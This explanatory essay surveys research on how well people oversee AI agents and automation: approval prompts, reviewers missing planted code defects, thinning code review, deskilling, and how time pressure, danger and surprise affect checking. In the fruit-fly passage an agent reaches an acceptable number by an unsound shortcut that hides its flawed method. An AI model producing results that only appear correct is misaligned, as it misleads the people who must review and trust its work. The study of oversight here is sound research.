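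But a rise in interruptions doesn't prove that people are monitoring closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". New users can also correct the agent by rejecting an approval prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, so total corrections may not have risen.

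Many interruptions are part of ordinary collaboration and are weak evidence of whether the user would notice a dangerous command. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Long runs are especially hard to watch. Most turns are short (the median is about 45 seconds), but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. According to Bainbridge's sources, people could keep watching a screen where little happened for only about half an hour.

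Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it elsewhere, as would be expected if experienced users were only changing their method of oversight. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. More autonomy was not associated with greater use of safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, in any of 110 comparisons.

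Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions either. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions unread, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much people used agents. Knowing about such problems clearly isn't enough to prevent careless approval, though it presumably doesn't cause it.

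These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample of developers, and 57% did say they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. So people seem to focus on the requests they consider risky, which is sensible if they can tell from the approval prompt which ones are dangerous.

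Watching an agent can replace approving each action when mistakes can be caught and undone in time. An agent that has misunderstood its task may spend ten minutes editing the wrong files, and a developer who notices after three can stop it and restore the old versions. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. An experienced user who has switched from reading approval prompts to relying on a stop button therefore has less protection than before against actions that can't be undone, unless a sandbox or an automated reviewer blocks them.

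## Reviewing an agent's finished work

A developer who lets an agent run without interruption still has to decide whether to accept its work. A permission prompt shows the operator one action to judge, but finished work arrives all at once, looks complete, and usually doesn't indicate which part needs checking. The reviewer has to work out what could be wrong and then find evidence that would reveal it.

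Choosing the right evidence can matter more than gathering a lot of it. A bookkeeper reviewing the table of forty paid invoices could add up the amounts, compare them with the bank statement and confirm that every order number exists. The forged invoice would pass all of these checks. The bookkeeper would catch it only by comparing its account number with the one on file or ringing the supplier.

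### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each person did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another, and visibly failed in the third. The researchers had planted the errors.

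Participants had to pass automatic tests before handing in their work. The correct code and the silently defective code passed, but the visibly failing code did not and included a comment explaining what was wrong with it. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and ask the agent questions.

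Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may therefore come from participants realising what the experiment was about, and practice could also have helped.

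The detection rate also depended heavily on the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged a class with the one that started just as it ended. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this. In another, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 fixed it. A different choice of defects would have changed the overall rate of 39% considerably. The rate may also be higher than in ordinary work, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

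After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the silent defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore tell a manager very little about whether they had fixed such a defect.

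Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was a little more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. However, people who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than those who gave low ones.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so these figures don't show that another five minutes of review would have exposed the missed defects. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62.2% compared with 42.5%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that judged reviewers by their activity could easily mistake careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not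 reliably predict who would succeed.

### Where the reviews broke down

Few people missed a defect because they ran only the required tests. Participants made at least one further check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got, and their counts imply the following breakdown of the 43 failures.

| How far the participant got | Defects not fixed |
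|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The general checks included rerunning the example that came with the task and asking the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, an example without a refund would always have given the correct total, as would a test with a cancelled charge. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have exposed the defect, since the total should have been zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect.

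Unlike the bookkeeper who approves a payment unread during a phone call, most of these people looked at the work and tested it, but they used tests that the faulty code could pass. They may have been complacent in choosing the tests or may not have known enough to choose better ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the second round, participants made extra checks about as often as in the first (in 91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their checks also seemed better aimed, though this improvement could be due to chance after adjusting for differences between tasks. Telling reviewers to "check more" might therefore achieve little if they repeat the checks they already make.

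Some participants handed the checking back to the agent. One copied out the instructions and asked it to handle the unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests, so someone still has to judge whether the tests are right.

Programmers find that difficult too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers each saw ten short functions. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the result and raises an error if it isn't. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. Researchers had proposed assertions as a way to save reviewers work, because they are much shorter than the code they describe.

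The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They accepted roughly half of the incorrect assertions and a larger share of the correct ones, so they weren't simply guessing, but they leaned towards accepting assertions.

Plain-English explanations did not make the programmers more accurate overall. When an explanation described the assertion badly, they did worse than with a good explanation but were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99). The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and newer models probably make different mistakes. Even so, a reviewer can't assume that a shorter piece of work with an explanation attached is easier to judge.

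### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake can make people pay attention again. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment let them see how long such an effect lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure prompts closer scrutiny but that the effect may fade after a single success. They call the evidence only suggestive because the 11 tasks came from six people.

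Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure. If the failure had temporarily raised their attention, their detection rate should later have returned to about 40%. It dropped to 9% instead, which is another reason for doubt. A correct task might have reassured people so much that they checked less than at the start, but the six people may also have been weaker reviewers. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment can't correct for differences between the people in each group.

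Discovering an error may make reviewers more alert only for a short time. That would be consistent with the 1993 gauge experiment, where people who saw early failures still missed later ones. A firm that discovers a forged payment in March probably shouldn't count on the discovery to keep its bookkeeper alert in June.

### When the answer is right but the method is wrong

In programming tasks like these, a reviewer can at least expose a defect by finding an input that gives the wrong output, but in research an agent can produce an acceptable number by an unacceptable method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case of this in a computational biology laboratory that builds test tasks for agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

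One task used recordings of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the margin the scientists allowed, but the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the scientists went back through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

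With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The scientists also already knew what the answer should be, which most reviewers don't. A scientist who gives an agent new data has no correct number to check the result against, and so has more reason to examine the method.

However, auditing every step can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Just reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and many people could have looked up the answer sooner.

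A well-chosen signal can make monitoring quicker. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, a biologist can see at a glance that something went wrong before the labelling started.

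The plot doesn't reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame, but the lines in the plot will still alternate as they should. The laboratory didn't watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a useful signal might look like, but not how well people monitor an agent with it.

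The scientists could also steer the agent in advance by putting more of the method into its instructions, but they disagreed about how much to include. A short prompt gave the goal and the data and left the agent to choose the method. A long prompt added the intermediate steps and details about the files. The project's supervisor worried that a long prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, letting the agent pass without working out the method itself.

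Supplying the method makes the task a weaker test of the agent's ability, but an operator who wants a correct result has good reason to do it. An instruction to average each fly's speed first might have prevented the shortcut. However, someone has to foresee the mistake, and an operator who must spell out every step saves less time by delegating. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run.

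These cases show why a reviewer may need to know how people in the field normally do the work. Someone without that knowledge could read the whole record and see nothing wrong with using one fly. The cases come from a single laboratory and were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often agents take such shortcuts.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Close review of this kind takes time, and agents leave reviewers less time for each piece of work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before a developer merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024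 to April 2026.

Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, and estimated that AI use accounted for an increase of about 50%. The rest of the growth occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

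The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. People reviewed 89% of pull requests at the start and 68% by the end. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

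An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading, so these figures don't measure the reviewers' detection rate. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. Review became thinner across the company as the volume grew, not just for AI-written code.

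Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. If thinner review had let through many changes that immediately broke the company's software, at least one of these measures should have worsened.

Reverts are much less informative about silent defects. Before a developer reverts a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to remove the change instead of repairing it. If the billing program from the experiment went into use, customers might complain about missing refunds months later, and a developer would probably correct the one faulty line, so the company would record no revert.

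A stable revert rate can therefore hide a rise in errors. For instance, if 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and developers soon notice 25 of them, reverting 10 and repairing 15, the revert rate is about 1%. If faulty changes rose to 80 and developers still noticed only 25 and reverted 10, the revert rate would stay the same while unnoticed faults rose from 25 to 55.

He and colleagues warn that reverts do not capture defects, incidents or hard-to-maintain code. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out a gradual decline. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The additional fixes might have repaired new AI-written errors or old ones that nobody had previously had time for, and the company's data cannot distinguish between the two.

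The revert rate may also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught many of the errors that people would have caught, and perhaps some that people would have missed. Or human reviewers may have caught few serious errors before, in which case the company lost little when they reviewed less. To find out, the company would have to seed errors in pull requests and count how many the people and the AI reviewers each catch.

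Human review of code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such a sign. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. The drop on other changes may be because some involved AI that left no trace, or because reviewers had less time for everything.

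*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little stake in a project's existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the opposite was true for changes written without AI. The lighter scrutiny seems risky because these contributors are less likely to know what their changes might break.

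### Whether reviewers keep the skill they need

A reviewer with enough time still has to know what a fault would look like. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern is consistent with review depending on skill in the work itself.

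Delegating work to agents may reduce the skill needed to review it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it does, because people who delegate get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and building up knowledge of the task, all of which a reviewer needs. Someone who relies on agents from the start may never acquire the skill. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their own coding skills as "getting rusty".

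*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that supports its argument with other people's findings. A direct test has to measure how well people work without the machine before and after they get used to it. The best-known test of this kind comes from medicine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers took 1,443 examinations done without AI and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

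The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

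But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test whether they were hurried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

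Two other results also complicate the study's message. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than their earlier rate without it. Either the AI only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own performance, or something else lowered the rate both with and without AI. Doctors also found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, at roughly 0.06 per examination.

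In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may reallocate their skills instead of losing them. If the AI reliably spots growths, doctors might practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. The study did not measure whether doctors got better at either. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

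Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a larger study from Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori also worked on the earlier study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least five millimetres.

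| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors' final rate was higher than their first, but nearly all of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. So these doctors found more polyps while using the AI, but they seem to have learned little from it that lasted.

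The Norwegian study is reassuring but can't rule out a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Ordinary learning over about a year and a half could also have masked a decline. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

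Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results might differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the loss disappears once doctors stop using AI, it would look more like a change of habit than lost knowledge. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, but long enough for them to start looking less carefully.

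Neither study tested how well doctors review an AI's finished work, which is a different task from searching without AI. If skills are reallocated, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest, people who delegate a lot might become better reviewers through practice. In the programming experiment, however, participants who often gave agents multi-step tasks were no more thorough than the others and fixed no more of the silent defects, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

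## How time pressure, danger and surprise change checking

Even a skilled reviewer may face time pressure, danger or surprise. All three are called stressful, but they affect checking in different ways. Time pressure means having too little time for the task, such as four minutes to approve forty payments before the bank's deadline. Danger is a threat of serious harm to the operator or to other people. Surprise comes from a sudden event that contradicts the operator's expectations, as when an agent that has paid invoices correctly for a year empties the account. A volatile market can produce time pressure and surprise together.

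The rule for when a check is worth making, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, gives a prediction for time pressure, danger and surprise. Time pressure makes every minute more valuable, which raises the burden of a check (*c*), so people should check less. Danger raises the loss from an error (*L*), so they should check more. A surprise should also make them check more, because it suggests that the chance of error (*p*) is higher than they thought.

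But stress can also change how well people check. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress and demanding conditions shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about whether to rely on a machine. If so, the detection rate (*d*) falls, and a frightened or startled operator may look harder for an error and still miss it.

### Too little time

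One theory, based on anchoring, is that people who see a machine's answer first adjust from it towards their own, and that when time is short they stop adjusting early and end up closer to the machine's answer.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles about sick aliens. Participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine for each alien. The best medicine earned one point, and a correct but second-best one earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 70%. It also named a symptom that supported its choice.

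In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. About half saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red if they took longer. Some participants had no AI help, some saw an AI recommendation with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, with a suggested 20 seconds to reconsider. The last two columns of the table show how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

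| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Matched poor advice, no timer | Matched poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's answer first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The timer made people who saw the AI's answer first much more likely to follow poor advice. They also sped up more than other AI users, from 76 seconds per puzzle to 41. Yet their scores hardly fell, while people without AI lost 15 points. Much of the extra deference was probably sensible, because an AI that scores 70% is worth following when people have too little time to solve a puzzle themselves. It would be less sensible if a few of the AI's errors did far more harm than the rest, such as approving a forged invoice.

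An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer, found no clear effect. Among those who saw the AI's answer first, 51% matched poor advice without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the timer kept up the same pace after it disappeared, which would have hidden any effect. If such habits also last in real jobs, a bookkeeper who learns to skim during the year-end rush may still be skimming in February, but the experiment followed people for only 20 minutes.

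People differed a good deal in how much poor advice they accepted. Those who accepted more in the first ten minutes of the main experiment tended to accept more in the last ten, with or without the timer. The half who accepted less scored higher than the AI alone even with the timer, while the other half did not. Personality questionnaires did little to distinguish the two groups.

Other experiments suggest that time pressure can help or harm performance, depending on how reliable the machine is. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulation of an unmanned aircraft, with an automated aid. Under time pressure, people depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was not. Rice and Keller had found the same increase in compliance in another experiment, according to *Retention of a time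 pressure heuristic in a target identification task*. People with plenty of time had often ignored a very reliable aid and done worse than the aid would have done alone.

Suppose a hurried operator would be right 70% of the time without help. Following an aid that is right 95% of the time would raise the operator's accuracy by 25 percentage points, while following one that is right 60% of the time would lower it by ten. Time pressure pushes people towards the aid in both cases, and they may not have time to discover that the second aid is a poor one.

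In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), participants accepted or rejected automated recommendations about which unmanned vehicle to send on each mission. They caught fewer of the wrong recommendations when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

### When hurry favours one's own answer

Time pressure can also make people rely on a machine less. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. People usually relied on the AI less when they had less time for this second decision, while cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

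This result fits with the others if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have. They would keep the machine's answer when it comes first, and their own when they have already committed to it, even if the machine has just flagged a mistake. The alien puzzles don't fit perfectly, because people who answered first became slightly more likely to match poor advice under the timer. But that timer shortened both stages, so people may have had a weaker answer of their own by the time they saw the AI's recommendation.

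Two luggage-screening experiments also suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on when an automated aid gives its advice. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. When the advice came before they looked, the shorter time hurt their performance as much as it hurt the performance of people without an aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter time did not hurt their performance. Hurrying did not improve performance in either experiment, even with a highly reliable aid, so the benefit that Rice and colleagues found may depend on the task.

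Most systems for overseeing agents show the machine's answer first. A permission prompt shows an action the agent has already chosen, and a table of paid invoices has every row already marked "matched". These experiments suggest that a hurried bookkeeper would be more likely to accept both than one with more time.

### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

Danger is harder to study, because researchers can't ethically put participants at real risk. Robinette, Li and colleagues came closest in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), for which they staged a fire. A robot first led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, and on some runs it entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

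While each participant completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was waiting with its lights on, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 participants followed the robot.

The researchers then tried more obvious failures on a further 16 people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that, in total, 27 of the 29 people whose robot had made mistakes followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 whose robot had made none.

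These results don't show that danger made people more trusting, because every participant experienced the fire and nobody knows how many would have followed the same robot on an ordinary day. The back exit was apparently real, so following the robot there was not obviously a mistake. The totals also include people who stood beside a robot instead of following it, and they may have been confused.

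The participants' explanations suggest several causes. In a column in Communications of the ACM, some of the researchers report that most participants said they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to mislead people. These answers resemble the authority explanation for deference. But Wagner and colleagues add that many participants hadn't noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. Those participants weren't really choosing the robot over the sign. Others had seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger, and several assumed it was part of the experiment.

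### The same choice on a screen

Danger seemed to make people more careful when the same research group moved the task to a computer. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner asked people online to find their way out of two simulated mazes that looked like offices. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long detour or stopped in a corner far from it.

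In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, 129 people read that they were in an emergency and would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

| | Chose the robot for the first maze | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at stake | 84.9% | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
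| Simulated emergency | 69.8% | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

People in the simulated emergency were more reluctant to use the robot at the start, and many said they didn't want to trust a machine with their lives. They also distinguished more sharply between good and bad robots. In the bonus experiment, many people who said they no longer trusted the robot used it again, some out of curiosity. Higher stakes seem to have made people act on what they had learned about the robot.

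The two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of danger. The emergency robot had arms and a sign, and the instructions described different odds of success. The conflict between simulated and staged emergencies is a clearer problem for generalising. In the researchers' more realistic simulation, the robot got lost on the way to a meeting before an emergency began, and people became much less willing to follow it. The researchers expected the same when they staged a fire in a real building, but nearly everyone followed the robot.

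This may be largely because the software in the simulations asked people whether they wanted the robot's guidance, so they had to think about it. Nobody asked the participants in the hallway, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that they may not have realised they had a choice. Smoke, noise and a physical robot could also have mattered, and no experiment has separated these causes.

An agent's operator usually works at a screen and answers explicit questions in the form of permission prompts. In both respects, the job is closer to the maze experiments than to the fire. But the maze participants answered their question only twice, and an operator who has answered fifty prompts that day may no longer treat each one as a choice.

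### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied danger to other people. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

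Before the task, according to UC Merced, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants later said they had taken the decisions seriously.

| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
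| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and its advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people tend strongly to trust unreliable AI too much in life-or-death decisions. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and a humanlike manner made only a small difference. People who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

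However, participants had little chance to find out that the advice was worthless, because they never learned whether they had been right and the picture in front of them no longer showed the symbol. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and assumes that the robot is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they should expect it to disagree with them in about four rounds out of twelve. The random robot disagreed in about six, which is too small a difference to show that its advice was worthless. Changing one's answer was reasonable given that assumption, but it was a mistake to assume that an unknown robot was so accurate.

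The experiment also had no low-stakes version, so it can't show whether the prospect of killing civilians made people defer more or less. The rates may just reflect how unsure participants were. Those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had started out about 66% confident, compared with about 49% for those who changed it. Similarly, people answering the film questions adopted an AI's answers about details they couldn't remember, with at most ten cents at stake.

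One result does suggest that the stakes made people careful. When the robot disagreed with them, participants were less willing to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

Holbrook and colleagues did not design the simulation to model real military procedures, and it can't predict what a trained drone crew would do. A crew could ask for another image, consult a colleague or wait. The more general lesson is that people who take a decision seriously, as instructed, may still accept bad advice if they have no evidence to test it against.

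### Surprise, and the loss of Air France 447

After a surprise, an operator who hasn't been following the system closely must work out what it was doing, which of its readings are still right and what it has already changed before they can check whether a proposed action makes sense. This problem hardly arises in these experiments, where participants knew the task and could see what they had to judge.

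Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the official list of causes, which begins with airspeed readings that briefly disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot switched off. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which their training had hardly covered.

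According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the copilot at the controls then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within a minute it was outside the range in which it could fly safely. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot mostly kept it up. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

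Before this, the pilots had discussed the turbulence ahead, warned the cabin crew, adjusted the radar and turned slightly to the left. The BEA found no serious reason to question how they had managed the flight up to that point. Then they were suddenly in charge of an aircraft whose condition they didn't understand, and the automation gave them little help in working it out. The screen listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message identified the airspeed readings as the cause. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have made the stall warning harder to recognise.

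The BEA thinks the copilot, under a heavy workload and strong emotion, probably trusted the flight director too much and followed it without checking it against anything else. The flight director is an automated aid that shows the pilot how to steer, using a pair of bars on the main display. It had vanished and then reappeared, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch it off. The BEA says the copilot may also have dismissed the stall warning because he thought the aircraft was flying too fast and because the flight director seemed to contradict the warning.

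Other crews had also doubted stall warnings when their airspeed readings failed, so the BEA expected that other pilots might do the same. Surprise can evidently make people distrust a machine that is right. The warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept and started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose.

The captain's return shows how difficult it is to step in late. He came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling fast but still near its cruising altitude. He hadn't seen what had happened, and to diagnose the problem he would have had to question the copilots, who could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. Bainbridge's plant operators avoided taking over uninformed by arriving early for their shifts.

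Pilots had practised stalls in simulators, but at low altitude and when they expected the warning. The BEA concluded that such exercises could not prepare a crew for the startle of a real stall. Laboratory studies have a similar limit, because participants who know they are in an experiment are usually waiting for something to happen. The first-failure experiments that Wickens describes also do not show how much of people's poor performance comes from surprise and how much from lack of practice.

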